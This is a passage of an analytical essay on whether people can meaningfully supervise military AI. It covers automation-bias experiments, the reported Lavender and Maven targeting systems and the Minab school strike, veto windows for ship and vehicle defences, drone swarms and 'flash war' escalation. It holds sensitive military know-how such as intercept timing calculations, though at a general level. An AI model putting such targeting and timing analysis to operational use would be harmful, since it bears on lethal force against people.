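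Participants who switched to the robot's answer may have been acting reasonably. Someone who expects to be right 72 per cent of the time, and thinks the robot is right 80 per cent of the time, should switch when they disagree. The robot told participants that it could make mistakes, but the experimenters never told them how they or the robot were doing, so they could not find out that its advice was worthless. The experiment shows that people place a lot of trust in an unfamiliar machine. An officer using a new target-recommendation system is in much the same position if nobody reports back on which strikes were mistakes.

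### What knowing about AI changes

Horowitz and Kahn ran a much larger study, with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly or fully obscured aircraft belonged to their own country or to an enemy. They then received advice from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The experimenters randomly varied whether the advice was correct, and whether they described its source as extensively tested and trained or as still in testing and training.

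People changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. The advice contradicted them in about half of those rounds. If they rarely switched when it agreed with them, they switched in roughly 46 per cent of disagreements, which is less often than in the robot experiment but still frequent.

Reliance on AI varied with a person's background in it, which Horowitz and Kahn measured by combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. People with the least background had a 20 per cent chance of switching their answer after AI advice. The figure rose to 25 per cent for people with somewhat more, then fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn explain this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

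A short introductory course on AI might therefore make officers more trusting, and only thorough training might make them less so. But the study compared people who already differed in background and did not train anyone. Few participants were near the top of the scale, and only 25 answered both knowledge questions perfectly.

A changed answer is also not necessarily a sign of bias. In the practice rounds, which had no time limit and showed the aircraft clearly, participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five, little better than chance, and people who are guessing lose nothing by taking advice. Horowitz and Kahn argue that the public is a reasonable stand-in for the junior personnel who do such work. An experienced analyst would presumably do better, however, and so would have more reason to resist bad advice. Consistent with this, participants who did better in practice were slightly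 less likely to change their answers.

Using a machine for a long time may also change the judgement a person needs to check it. In three experiments, *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* found that people relied too much on a biased AI in a classification task. People who had used the AI kept making its mistakes after the experimenters took it away. An officer who has worked with a system for a year may therefore share some of its errors and not recognise them.

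### When people reject good advice

Sometimes people trust machines too little, which researchers call algorithm aversion. Horowitz and Kahn cite research in which people became more distrustful of a system after it failed, even if it was normally very reliable. In their own experiment, about half of the advice was correct, so people who kept their first answer were often rejecting good advice. Participants changed their answers most often when the advice came from a human analyst with extensive training, but they preferred the algorithm when the adviser was still in training.

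*Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on ethical decisions in the military, found more open distrust. Participants often questioned whether a robot could understand right and wrong, even when they agreed with its suggestion. One called the system "useful for intel, but I do not particularly trust it for advice". None of those advised by the robot reported following it blindly, though people may not notice or admit how much advice has influenced them.

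These results don't necessarily conflict with the experiments on overtrust. People may trust a machine to identify what is in a picture but not to decide what they should do about it. That would be only slightly reassuring in targeting, where the moral question is often easy once the factual one is answered. Hardly any officer would knowingly approve a strike on a school, but an officer might approve one if the system listed the school as a naval base.

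Rejecting the machine's advice can also be dangerous. For example, an officer might approve a strike on a school after dismissing the software's warning about the building as a glitch.

### What is known about Lavender

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham described an Israeli system called Lavender in *+972 Magazine* and its Hebrew-language partner *Local Call*, relying on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said Lavender rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to an armed group, and at one point had marked as many as 37,000 as suspected militants. According to the officers, the army checked a sample of the results, found the system right about 90 per cent of the time and then approved its wide use. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that it was a man.

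The Israeli army denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is a militant. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people the army could attack. It said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently and check that an attack would be lawful.

Both sides therefore accept that a tool compiles information about suspected members of armed groups. They disagree about whether it judges who is a militant and, more importantly for supervision, about how analysts then checked its output. Their accounts of the checking could both be true, because the army described its rules and the officers described their habits. But the allegation that reviews took 20 seconds rests on anonymous testimony, and the army has not released review records that could confirm or refute it. The Washington Institute's *AI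 Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026), by an American air force officer, lists Lavender among the AI-assisted systems that Israel has used for years to recommend targets, which is closer to the officers' description than to the army's.

### Twenty seconds or thirty minutes

The officers' figures make a useful example, whether or not they are accurate. Suppose a system recommends 1,000 targets, 100 of them wrong. If an officer spends 20 seconds on each target, the list takes just over five and a half hours. At 30 minutes each, it takes 500 hours, or more than sixty eight-hour shifts.

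The table shows how many wrong targets reviewers would still approve if they approved all 900 correct targets and caught different shares of the wrong ones. The catch rates are assumed, not measured.

| Assumed share of wrong targets caught | Wrong targets refused | Wrong targets approved | Wrong targets as a share of all approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100 | 10% |
| 20% | 20 | 80 | 8.2% |
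| 80% | 80 | 20 | 2.2% |

If the quick review catches 20 per cent of the mistakes and the slow one 80 per cent, the slow review takes about 494 more hours and prevents 60 more mistaken attacks. Preventing each attack on the wrong person or building therefore takes roughly eight extra hours of work, which does not seem long. Slow reviewers might also refuse some correct targets. If they wrongly refused 5 per cent of them, the army would lose 45 legitimate targets, at least until somebody looked at them again.

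But more time helps only if the officer has other information to check the recommendation against. An officer who has only the data that the machine used could study it for half an hour and still catch only 20 mistakes. This seems to have been part of the problem in the 2026 strike on a school in Iran.

### Maven and the war in Iran

When the United States went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, it used the Maven Smart System, made by Palantir. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, describes how Maven combines radar signals, satellite and drone imagery and electronic communications into one picture. It can identify targets and suggest which unit should strike them and with what weapons. A commander can then click on a screen to choose a target and a way to attack it. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), an opinion article in *Foreign Policy In Focus*,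 cites Reuters for the claim that Maven supported almost all American strikes.

By the White House's count, American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the campaign, and they reportedly hit over 1,000 in the first 24 hours. According to The Washington Institute, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said that AI had shortened work from hours or days to seconds.

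Accounts differ on how much of the target selection the software did. The Decoder writes that Claude, a language model from the AI company Anthropic that was part of Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude "does not directly create targets" but works with Maven to identify points of interest. Pentagon officials maintain that Maven neither selects nor removes targets by itself, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which draws on reporting by Bloomberg. These accounts may differ less than they appear to, because a point of interest on a commander's screen can easily become a recommendation if nobody has time to question it.

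### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children, though other counts differ slightly. Unnamed American officials have told several news organisations that the United States was responsible. The US government has not formally accepted this, although Cooper testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack. By late November 2026, the Pentagon had not released the findings of its investigation.

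Early reports mostly found that the software was not at fault. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), published in March, cited former military officials and people familiar with the campaign. The school was on the site of a Revolutionary Guard compound, which had probably been on a target list that Central Command had built over decades. People would have reviewed the target in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike, but Albergotti's sources thought they would have had little reason to doubt it unless they compared new satellite images with old ones. Albergotti argued that AI was unlikely to have made this mistake, since even an internet search could have revealed the school.

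In September, reports of the Pentagon's unreleased review gave the software a larger role. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation in which officials described a series of preventable failures, including too much reliance on AI. *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (ifeng), adds details from American reporting. Satellite images from 2018 already showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019, but recorded them in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database. Some staff at Central Command had expected Maven to flag out-of-date or inconsistent information. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in the intelligence.

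The two explanations are more compatible than the headlines suggest. People failed to update the database, and other people apparently took the lack of a warning from Maven as a sign that the database was fine. That would be a subtler automation bias than in the experiments, because people only had to assume that Maven was checking something it wasn't, rather than give up a correct answer on a machine's advice. All of this comes from unnamed officials, and nothing published so far establishes whether Maven recommended the site or how long any officer looked at it.

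It also seems unlikely that the reviewers lacked time, at least over the whole campaign. Spending 30 minutes on each of 13,000 targets would take 6,500 hours, or about 171 hours a day over 38 days. Twenty-two officers could cover that in eight-hour shifts. A large headquarters could find that many, and planners had chosen many of the targets long before the war. Reviewers have less time for targets that appear without warning and soon move. Steven Feldstein, a former American official whom O'Connor interviewed, called the time that operators have for reviewing intelligence "exceedingly small". Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September warned that human approval may not be enough, as Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

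An older case involved a target of that kind. During the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria in 2019, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) bases its account of Maven's role on a book by the journalist Katrina Manson. The attack killed two men and tore off the arm of a third, Barakat, who said that they were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim of civilian harm and never released the results of a second review. A person approved the attack, but did so during a raid, when everyone had good reason to expect enemies and Maven had just pointed out a vehicle.

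How far an officer should trust Maven depends partly on its accuracy. According to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 and Air Force Times repeats, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, its accuracy fell below 30 per cent. The software has probably improved since then. But even perfect object recognition would not have saved the school if the system had correctly matched the building to a database entry that was years out of date.

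### Petrov's refusal

Supporters of human review often point to Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on duty at a missile-warning centre near Moscow on the night of 26 September 1983. The centre's satellite system indicated that the United States had launched one nuclear missile, and then four more. The computer gave the warning its highest reliability rating. Petrov correctly told his superiors that it was a false alarm. The satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

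Petrov's position was closer to the approving officer's than to the sailor's. The warning system could not launch anything by itself. Someone had to report its alarm up the chain of command as real, and nobody knows what the Soviet leadership would have done if Petrov had done so.

Petrov later gave several reasons for doubting the warning. He thought a real American attack would begin with hundreds of missiles, not five. He knew the satellite system was new and did not fully trust it. Ground radar, which worked independently of the satellites, showed no missiles. He also had only one alarm to consider, so he could give it his full attention.

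Most of these conditions are missing when an officer works through a long list of recommendations. Five missiles made no sense as the start of a nuclear war, but one wrong name on a list of 1,000 suspected militants looks much like the rest. The officer may also have no independent check like the ground radar. And if the system has seemed reliable for months, the officer has less reason to doubt it than Petrov had to doubt a new one.

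It is also hard to generalise from his story. Petrov said afterwards that he had not been certain, and his reasoning about the number of missiles would have been just as persuasive if the Americans had launched a small attack. The crew of the Vincennes also relied on their expectations of how an enemy would behave, and they shot down an airliner. Petrov's case shows that a person can overrule a machine's high-confidence warning at a critical moment, but a single case can't show how often people will.

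### Ways to make approval count

The experiments suggest that it is not enough to hide the machine's answer until the officer has formed an opinion, as one proposal recommends. Participants in both the robot study and the nine-country study committed themselves before they saw any advice, and many still changed their minds. But their first answers were recorded, and in the robot study these were much more accurate than the later ones. An army could keep the same kind of record and send every disagreement between officer and machine to a second officer, so that the first could not settle it by giving in.

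Hiding a machine's recommendation is also harder for a target than for a picture, because an officer who receives a file on a house can guess that the machine recommended it. To make the review blind, the army would have to mix in houses that the machine had not recommended, which could easily double the work. If the officer has used the system long enough to absorb its mistakes, even a blind first opinion might repeat them.

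Requiring independent evidence deals more directly with what went wrong in Minab. In the example with 100 wrong targets, two officers who each catch 20 per cent of mistakes independently would let 64 through, since the second would catch 16 of the 80 that the first missed. If both consult the same outdated database, they will tend to miss the same mistakes, and close to 80 could still get through. The evidence therefore has to come from a source that the recommendation didn't use, such as a recent photograph or a local business directory.

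Central Command has partly done this. The Yeshiva World describes dozens of changes to Maven since the strike, which let it reassess old intelligence, flag inconsistencies and help analysts work out whether a building is civilian. The military has also added more publicly available information and tightened its reviews of planned targets. These changes are sensible, but some staff already expected Maven to catch outdated information when it did not. Now that it often will, they may trust information even more when Maven hasn't flagged it. Maven still cannot correct the official databases itself.

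A strict rule requiring independent evidence would also sometimes let a real militant escape. For some targets, the only evidence may be the phone data that produced the recommendation, and the army would then have to gather other evidence or leave the target alone.

A third option is to plant known errors. Airport security software similarly inserts images of fake weapons into X-rays of luggage to see whether screeners notice them. Targeting software could add invented targets to an officer's list and, if the officer approved one, remove it before it reached a weapon. If the officer refused 4 out of 20, the best estimate of the catch rate would be 20 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6 to 44 per cent. If the officer refused 40 out of 200, the range would narrow to about 15 to 26 per cent. An army could then replace the assumed rates in the table with measured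 ones.

Planted errors might also keep officers alert, because people tend to miss things that rarely appear. In an experiment that Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues published in 2005, people searching images missed 7 per cent of the objects they were looking for when half of the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one in a hundred did. But the method works only for mistakes that somebody has thought of. If the planted errors are all obvious, such as clearly marked hospitals, officers will score well and still approve a school that the database lists as a barracks.

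An army has to investigate its own strikes to find the mistakes nobody thought of. Larry Lewis, who advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that checking afterwards whether a decision was right matters more than whether a human or a machine made it. In his experience, civilian deaths often came from "false assumptions that go unchallenged", and AI that copies existing practice can make that kind of error faster. He added that armed forces don't get features to prevent civilian harm because they rarely ask for them.

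The simplest remedy is to limit how many targets an officer may approve in a day. Ten officers working eight hours each could review 14,400 recommendations at 20 seconds each, but only 160 at 30 minutes each. A limit would help most if officers used the extra time to consult independent evidence, and it is easy to enforce because targets can't be attacked without approval. Commanders will object that they need the speed, and this objection is serious when a missile launcher is about to fire or drive away. Such targets might need a separate, faster procedure with its own safeguards.

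The case for approving targets quickly is weaker for buildings, which don't move. According to an Axios report that O'Connor cites, Cooper was telling officials in Washington by July that American forces had nearly run out of designated targets in Iran. The war was still going on in November. A slower review would have delayed many of the strikes on those targets by days or weeks, at some military disadvantage, but it would also have given someone time to look at a recent picture of the school.

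## Weapons that act faster than a person can respond

An officer reviewing a building as a potential target can take another half hour because the building will still be there, but a sailor whose ship is under missile attack has seconds, and a tank crew under rocket fire may have less than a second. Whether anyone can supervise a weapon at these speeds depends on its veto window, the time between when the weapon signals an attack and the last moment a person can stop it.

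### How long a human response takes

People often give human reaction time as about a quarter of a second, which is roughly how long someone in a laboratory takes to press a button when a light comes on. That person knows the light is coming and has only one possible response, so they don't have to recognise anything or decide what to do.

People react more slowly when the task is less artificial. In a 2000 review, the psychologist Marc Green estimated that drivers take about 0.7 seconds to brake when they expect to, 1.25 seconds when the car ahead brakes unexpectedly, and 1.5 seconds when something surprising enters the road. Even then, drivers rarely have to consider whether they should brake.

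A pilot who sees another aircraft approaching has a task more like a weapons operator's. The US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance on avoiding collisions breaks the pilot's response down like this:

| Step | What the pilot does | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Sees an object | 0.1 |
| Recognising | Recognises it as an aircraft | 1.0 |
| Recognising | Realises that it is on a collision course | 5.0 |
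| Deciding | Chooses which way to turn | 4.0 |
| Acting | Moves the controls | 0.4 |
| Total | | 10.5 |

These are planning estimates, and individual pilots vary. But noticing and acting together take only half a second, while recognising and deciding take ten seconds, so the laboratory figure leaves out nearly all of a supervisor's work.

A decision to kill could take even longer, because the operator has to consider whether the object might be an airliner, while a pilot who turns away unnecessarily does little harm. But an operator who has been following the object for some time has already done part of the work of recognising it. Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, allow a few minutes for deliberation, but don't say how they arrived at that figure.

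Chess gives some idea of how little a person may add when time is short. Teams of people and computers used to beat either playing alone. But in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) notes that when players had only 30 to 60 seconds a move, the human added nothing and could introduce errors. He compares this to defending against a large salvo of missiles. The comparison is a little unfair to supervisors, who only have to notice a terrible move rather than find the best one.

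### A missile 25 kilometres away

A missile flying at 800 metres per second that a ship first detects at 25 km arrives in about 31 seconds (25,000 ÷ 800). The crew can't use all of that time, because the radar has to track the missile long enough for the computer to work out where it is going, and the interceptor has to fly out to meet it.

SIPRI's *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017) reports that Rapier, a British air defence missile, took six seconds from detecting a target to launching. Suppose the ship's system also needs six seconds before it can announce an attack. Suppose too that its interceptor averages 1,000 metres per second and must hit the missile at least 5 km from the ship. The missile reaches that point after 25 seconds, and the interceptor needs 5 seconds to get there, so the veto window before launch is:

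25 − 5 − 6 = 14 seconds

This is slightly more than the 10.5 seconds the pilot needs. If the crew can destroy the interceptor in flight, they gain up to 5 more seconds.

The window is shorter if the captain wants time for a second shot in case the first misses. If the crew need two seconds to see the result, the first interceptor has to meet the missile 18 seconds after detection, when it is still 10.6 km away. The interceptor must therefore launch 7.4 seconds after detection, which reduces the window to 1.4 seconds. If four missiles arrive together and the captain takes only one shot at each, the 14-second window allows 3.5 seconds per missile.

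A crew may also fail to see a low-flying missile until it is well inside the range of their longer-range interceptors, as Navy Times' *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely* explains. In the table, if the crew first sees the missile at 10 km, the interceptor cannot reach it in time, but a gun that fires shells at an average of 1,000 metres per second can still hit it 1.5 km from the ship.

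| Situation | Time from detection to impact | Latest time to fire | Veto window before firing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile seen at 25 km, one interceptor | 31 s | 20 s | 14 s |
| Same missile, with time for a second interceptor | 31 s | 7.4 s | 1.4 s |
| Missile seen at 10 km, interceptor | 12.5 s | 1.3 s | None |
| Missile seen at 10 km, gun | 12.5 s | 9.1 s | 3.1 s |

Someone who believed that people respond in a quarter of a second would think that even 1.4 seconds was plenty.

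Slower missiles can get just as close. On 30 January 2024, the Phalanx gun on the American destroyer USS Gravely shot down a cruise missile about a mile away in the Red Sea, as Lendon reported in *A Houthi missile was just seconds from hitting a US warship*. Tollast (2024), in *US warship intercepts Houthi missile seconds from impact*, puts the speed of such missiles at around 1,100 km/h. At that speed, the missile would have hit the ship about five seconds later, and a crew who saw it at 25 km would have had 82 seconds before impact. Early reports did not establish when the crew first saw the missile or why the ship's other defences had not stopped it.

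### A rocket 100 metres away

A rocket fired at a vehicle from 100 metres away, travelling at 300 metres per second, arrives in a third of a second. With the laboratory reaction time of 0.25 seconds, a very alert gunner could press a button while the rocket was still 25 metres away, which would leave the defence only 0.08 seconds to work. The gunner would also have to press the button at every flash.

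Even a machine with human reflexes would be too slow to stop an anti-tank missile fired from close range. SIPRI cites an estimate that a vehicle's defences need at least 400 metres to stop a typical missile if they take 300 milliseconds to react, but only 10 metres if they take half a millisecond. A person would have the pilot's 10.5 seconds only if the attacker fired from more than 3 km away, far beyond the useful range of a shoulder-fired rocket.

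Liu and Xu (2025) write in *Human-controllable AI* that people cannot directly supervise systems that act faster than human reaction. That is true of the rocket. The missile case is less clear-cut, because supervision depends on how much time the whole engagement leaves, not on how fast the computer works. A computer might identify a missile in a millisecond and still leave the crew 14 seconds or more to object.

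### Ship guns and missile defences

Close-in guns defend a ship in the last few seconds before an incoming object would hit it. In *Close-in Weapons Systems*, an article for the US Navy, Kunstmann (2025) describes their purpose as "automated responses that exceed human reaction times". Phalanx, one such gun, calculates whether an object is approaching, whether its path would hit the ship and whether its speed falls between limits that the crew can adjust.

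These criteria describe a missile well, but other objects can also meet them. SIPRI notes that few close-in guns have equipment for checking whether an aircraft is friendly. In 1996 a Phalanx on the Japanese destroyer Yūgiri shot down an American aircraft that was towing a practice target. Both crew members ejected and survived. Investigators found that the ship's gunnery officer had ordered the gun to fire before the aircraft was clear, and the gun then acted too quickly for anyone to correct the mistake.

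Longer-range missile defences give crews more choice. According to SIPRI, crews choose between approval and automatic mode depending on how imminent the threat is. On ships with the Aegis combat system, crews use the fully automatic mode only for self-defence against anti-ship cruise missiles. They also update their systems with the flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft to mark out zones where it is safe to shoot.

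A person therefore still switches the system on, chooses its mode, sets the sector and speeds it covers, and switches it off. These tasks require judgement. A captain who leaves a gun in automatic mode after an attack endangers passing aircraft, but switching it off too early endangers the crew. The captain may have minutes or hours to make these decisions, so a person can often supervise the gun's use properly even when they cannot supervise any individual shot.

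### Vehicle protection systems

An active protection system detects a rocket or missile approaching an armoured vehicle and shoots it down or throws it off course. SIPRI found 17 models, the oldest from 1978, and all of them could do this without human involvement because there is no time for anyone to authorise or supervise a shot. The crew can shut the system down between attacks.

Israel's Trophy is the best-known example. According to Breaking Defense, its computer fires only when it identifies a real threat that is likely to hit, so a stray bullet or a bird landing on the turret doesn't set it off. The manufacturer's page, Leonardo DRS's *Trophy Active Protection System*, says users can define the zones it protects. SIPRI reports that when Trophy is on an uncrewed vehicle, it shuts down if the vehicle loses contact with its operator. The designers evidently preferred risking the loss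 of the vehicle to leaving the system running when nobody could stop it.

The main danger is to people near the vehicle. Many of these systems use explosive rounds, and for years the danger to bystanders was one of the American military's reasons for not adopting them. A commander can reduce the risk by keeping infantry away from the vehicle or by switching the system off in a crowded street. Either choice leaves the vehicle more exposed, since infantry protect tanks and a crowded street is a good place for an ambush. The commander has to weigh these risks before a rocket appears, because there is no time to do so afterwards.

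### Coordinated swarms

A swarm of drones can be hard to supervise even if each one flies no faster than a car, because there are many of them and they influence one another. An article in War on the Rocks gives the example of CODE, an American programme in which hundreds of drones share information and change their behaviour in response, making it hard for a person to follow what they are doing. If one person had to approve 100 attacks at 10 seconds each, the last drone would wait almost 17 minutes.

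One person can direct a swarm through a plan and general orders, as at Fort Campbell. SIPRI also describes dividing the work among several people, one of whom approves only high-risk actions. That person can veto such actions, provided that the software can recognise them and the drones have time to wait for a decision.

When drones in a swarm agree on a plan by voting or bidding for tasks, they may need several rounds to settle on a good one, so a person might have time to approve the plan while they are still forming it. A central computer can coordinate the drones sooner, but they then depend on radio links that an enemy can jam. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that once two opposing swarms are fighting at close range, he expects people to be more like coaches on the sidelines, able to change the general instructions but not to intervene in each exchange.

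### The argument from speed

Many people think that human approval will eventually become unaffordable in war generally. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Enemies will let machines decide when to attack.
2. A force that waits for human approval will act more slowly than one that doesn't.
3. The slower force will lose.
4. Therefore, a force that wants to win must give up human approval.

Thomas Adams made an early version of this argument in *Future Warfare and the Decline of Human Decisionmaking* (2001). He expected weapons to become too fast, small and numerous for people to direct, in surroundings too complex for people to understand. Robert Work, then the US deputy defence secretary, made the competitive part of the argument explicit in 2016. He said the United States would delegate authority to machines only for things faster than human reactions, such as cyber and electronic warfare,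 but might face a competitor "more willing to delegate authority to machines than we are" and would then have to decide how to compete.

Scharre told 80,000 Hours that there will be strong pressure to remove people from the loop in at least some kinds of fighting. The War on the Rocks article supports removing them where weapons have to respond at superhuman speed, as in defending a ship, because a human in the loop produces worse results there. This claim is narrower than Adams's and easier to defend.

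The premise about enemies is already partly true, as the autonomous drones in Ukraine show. But jamming has probably done more than speed to encourage autonomy there. A person can't approve an attack by a drone that has lost its radio link, however much time there is. Buyers of weapons also don't always want the fastest option. The South Korean company DODAAM designed a sentry gun, the Super aEgis II, to detect and shoot people without human involvement. Prospective customers worried that it would make mistakes, so the company added safeguards. According to SIPRI, DODAAM said that every current user had set the gun to require a person's approval. This is practical for a sentry gun because an operator has time to think while someone approaches a fence on foot.

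In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, Lindsay (2023) jokes that war at machine speed "is just 10 years away, and it always will be". AI has improved a great deal since then, but he also points to armed forces' growing coordination problems, which faster software doesn't necessarily solve.

Human approval doesn't slow an attack if it happens during a step that takes time anyway. Suppose a reconnaissance drone finds a parked missile launcher, and an attack drone needs ten minutes to reach it. If the attack drone waits on the ground for a 30-second approval, the attack takes 5 per cent longer. If it takes off at once and the crew decides while it is in the air, approval adds no time. The crew needs a working radio link to do this, but doesn't have to decide any faster.

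The claim that slower forces lose is most convincing for defence against incoming munitions, because the defender cannot delay a missile's arrival. It may also hold for close-range combat between aircraft and for fighting between swarms. Altmann and Sauer point out that even a short delay on the radio link puts a remotely controlled aircraft at a disadvantage against an autonomous one. Speed matters much less against buildings, dug-in troops or a vehicle that will be in the same place in five minutes.

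Speed also gives a force little advantage if the weapon hits the wrong target. Scharre notes that Patriot shot down friendly aircraft in two of its 11 engagements in the 2003 war, or 18 per cent. Army investigators called the rate "unacceptable".

The conclusion therefore follows only when a person would need more time to decide than the engagement allows. That is true of the rocket at 100 metres and many uses of close-in guns, but not of a drone that searches a town for an hour. American policy exempts some defensive systems that must act this fast. Urgent cases could become more common, though. Scharre thinks that over several decades today's narrow area of automatic defence could expand to cover whole fronts, with thousands of drones on each side.

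### Whether machines could escalate a conflict by accident

Altmann and Sauer accept that competition for speed will push armed forces to remove people from the control of weapons, but they consider this a reason to prohibit autonomous weapons. Both belong to ICRAC, the committee that Sharkey chairs.

In one scenario, two countries in a crisis have placed drone swarms close together. Each side's software must respond to signs of an attack within a split second, or it may lose its drones. One swarm's software mistakes a glint of sunlight for a rocket launch and counter-attacks, and the other swarm responds to what is now a real attack. Neither side could have tested for this beforehand, because neither would show the other its software. Johnson, in *Artificial intelligence, drone swarming and escalation risks in future warfare*, worries that nuclear powers could face similar pressure to use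 their weapons before they lose them.

Autonomous weapons on opposing sides have not yet clashed in this way, so the evidence comes from other automated systems. In April 2011, two booksellers' pricing programs on Amazon reacted to each other until the price of an out-of-print biology textbook reached $23.7 million. Nobody had bought the book by the time one of the sellers noticed.

The more serious comparison is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones share index lost nearly 10 per cent of its value within minutes. According to the American regulators' report, which Scharre summarises, a program sold in 20 minutes what would normally take several hours to sell. High-speed trading programs reacted to the sale and to one another, and prices collapsed. Others dispute this account. In 2015 American prosecutors charged a London trader with manipulating the market, and independent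 research points to several causes acting together. Scharre concludes that automated trading at least made the crash worse.

Stock exchanges have circuit breakers that suspend trading when prices move too fast. On one day in August 2015, more than 1,000 of them tripped. Scharre argues that war has no outside authority that can pause it in this way. In Foreign Policy (2018), he called the military equivalent of these rapid price moves a "flash war".

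He also explains why a fast failure can be worse than a human mistake. The damage depends on how much harm the weapon does in a given time and how long people take to stop it. If a faulty weapon makes a wrong attack every 5 seconds and its crew need a minute to understand the problem and shut it down, it makes 12 wrong attacks. If 50 weapons run the same software and meet the same conditions, together they make 600. The Patriot crews made terrible mistakes, but they could stop after each one.

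The comparison with markets has limits. Trading programs can buy and sell almost without physical constraint, but drones have to fly to their targets and weapons run out of ammunition. Phalanx fires up to 4,500 rounds a minute and holds about 1,550, so it is empty after about 20 seconds of continuous fire. A clash between machines also doesn't commit governments to war. Iran did not declare war on the United States after the Vincennes shot down one of its airliners. Leaders may have hours to decide what to do after a clash between swarms, unless they believe they will lose their remaining forces if they wait.

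Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, objects more broadly that there is too little evidence to settle the question empirically, and thinks that many predictions of escalation assume states will act against their own interests. Armed forces want weapons that work and stay under their control, and leaders dislike losing the ability to decide when a conflict escalates. Software that detects a launch sooner could also give people more time to think. But he accepts that hurried people tend to rely on snap judgements, and that early enthusiasm for a technology can make people trust it too much.

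Horowitz writes mainly about nuclear weapons, which governments guard far more closely than small drones, so his reassurance is weaker for a drone swarm that a junior commander can launch. SIPRI (2025) also connects the two subjects, warning that military AI outside nuclear weapons may shorten the time for decisions in a crisis and make miscalculation more likely.

The lack of evidence doesn't settle the matter for either side. In *Autonomous weapon systems*, an article for the US Air Force's university, Leys acknowledges the danger of mistaking projections for data, but replies that defence planners have always had to make predictions from limited evidence. An accidental clash between closely placed swarms seems quite plausible, but it is much more speculative that the clash would grow into a war before anyone could intervene.

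### Whether to slow weapons down

Slowing every weapon to human speed would make vehicle protection systems useless and many ships easier to sink. Such a limit would also be hard to enforce. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that a speed limit on war is appealing, but that he doesn't know how it would work in practice. Altmann and Sauer point out that the difference between an autonomous weapon and a remotely controlled one may be a single checkbox in the software, so a country could turn autonomy back on within minutes of an inspection.

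Distance may be easier to regulate than software. If two swarms are 2 km apart and fly at 50 metres per second, one can reach the other in 40 seconds. At 20 km, it needs 400 seconds, or nearly seven minutes, which is enough for the deliberation Altmann and Sauer have in mind. They consider an agreement to limit encounters between swarms, but doubt that countries with such weapons would accept the loss of military capability. Horowitz suggests a more modest Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modelled on the Cold War agreement on incidents at sea. It would give countries a forum for sharing information about their deployments, making an accident less likely to look like an attack.

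A country can also gain time without anyone else's consent by detecting threats earlier. If a radar aircraft detects the 800-metre-per-second missile at 50 km instead of 25, the ship's crew gain another 31 seconds. That would help human supervision more than any improvement to the stop button, although commanders might use the extra time to fire more shots.

An armed force could also let machines intercept munitions at full speed but require a person to approve any attack on whoever launched them. Trophy calculates where a rocket came from and reports this to the crew. It has only a fraction of a second to stop the rocket, but the crew can usually wait a little longer before firing back. The person who fired the rocket may have run away, and a family may live in the building it came from. Waiting gives the attacker a chance to escape or shoot again, but the crew's protection against the next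 rocket doesn't depend on how quickly they fire back, as long as Trophy is still working and has ammunition.

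## Whether decisions made before launch can replace live supervision

A crew that has lost contact with its drone cannot supervise it, even if it flies slowly. Some lawyers, engineers and military officers think people can still control such a weapon through what they do before launch. Designers decide what it can recognise, testers find out how often it fails, planners choose where and when to use it, and a commander decides whether to send it. If they all do their jobs well, the weapon should attack only what they would have wanted it to.

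Preparation before launch can be useful even if it is imperfect, because live supervision is often poor. Operators get bored, trust the machine too much or have only seconds to react. Designers and planners may have months, and they don't work under fire.

### How limits narrow what a weapon can do

A limit on target type restricts what the weapon may attack. A drone whose software accepts only tanks should ignore a bus, if it can tell them apart.

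Confining the weapon to a set area lets planners find out beforehand who lives there and which roads they use. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) describes a Swedish drone that chose its own target but relied on a map a person had drawn.

A limit on duration reduces how long the planners' information has to stay true. A limit on the number of attacks caps the damage from mistakes, though it doesn't make any single mistake less likely. A drone that destroys itself when it attacks can make at most one mistaken attack, so ten such drones can make at most ten.

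Area and duration work together. Suppose that civilian vehicles enter each square kilometre at random, on average once every two hours. The chance that at least one appears while the weapon is searching is:

Chance = 1 − e^(−0.5 × square kilometres × hours)

| Area searched | 10 minutes | 1 hour | 6 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 square kilometre | 8% | 39% | 95% |
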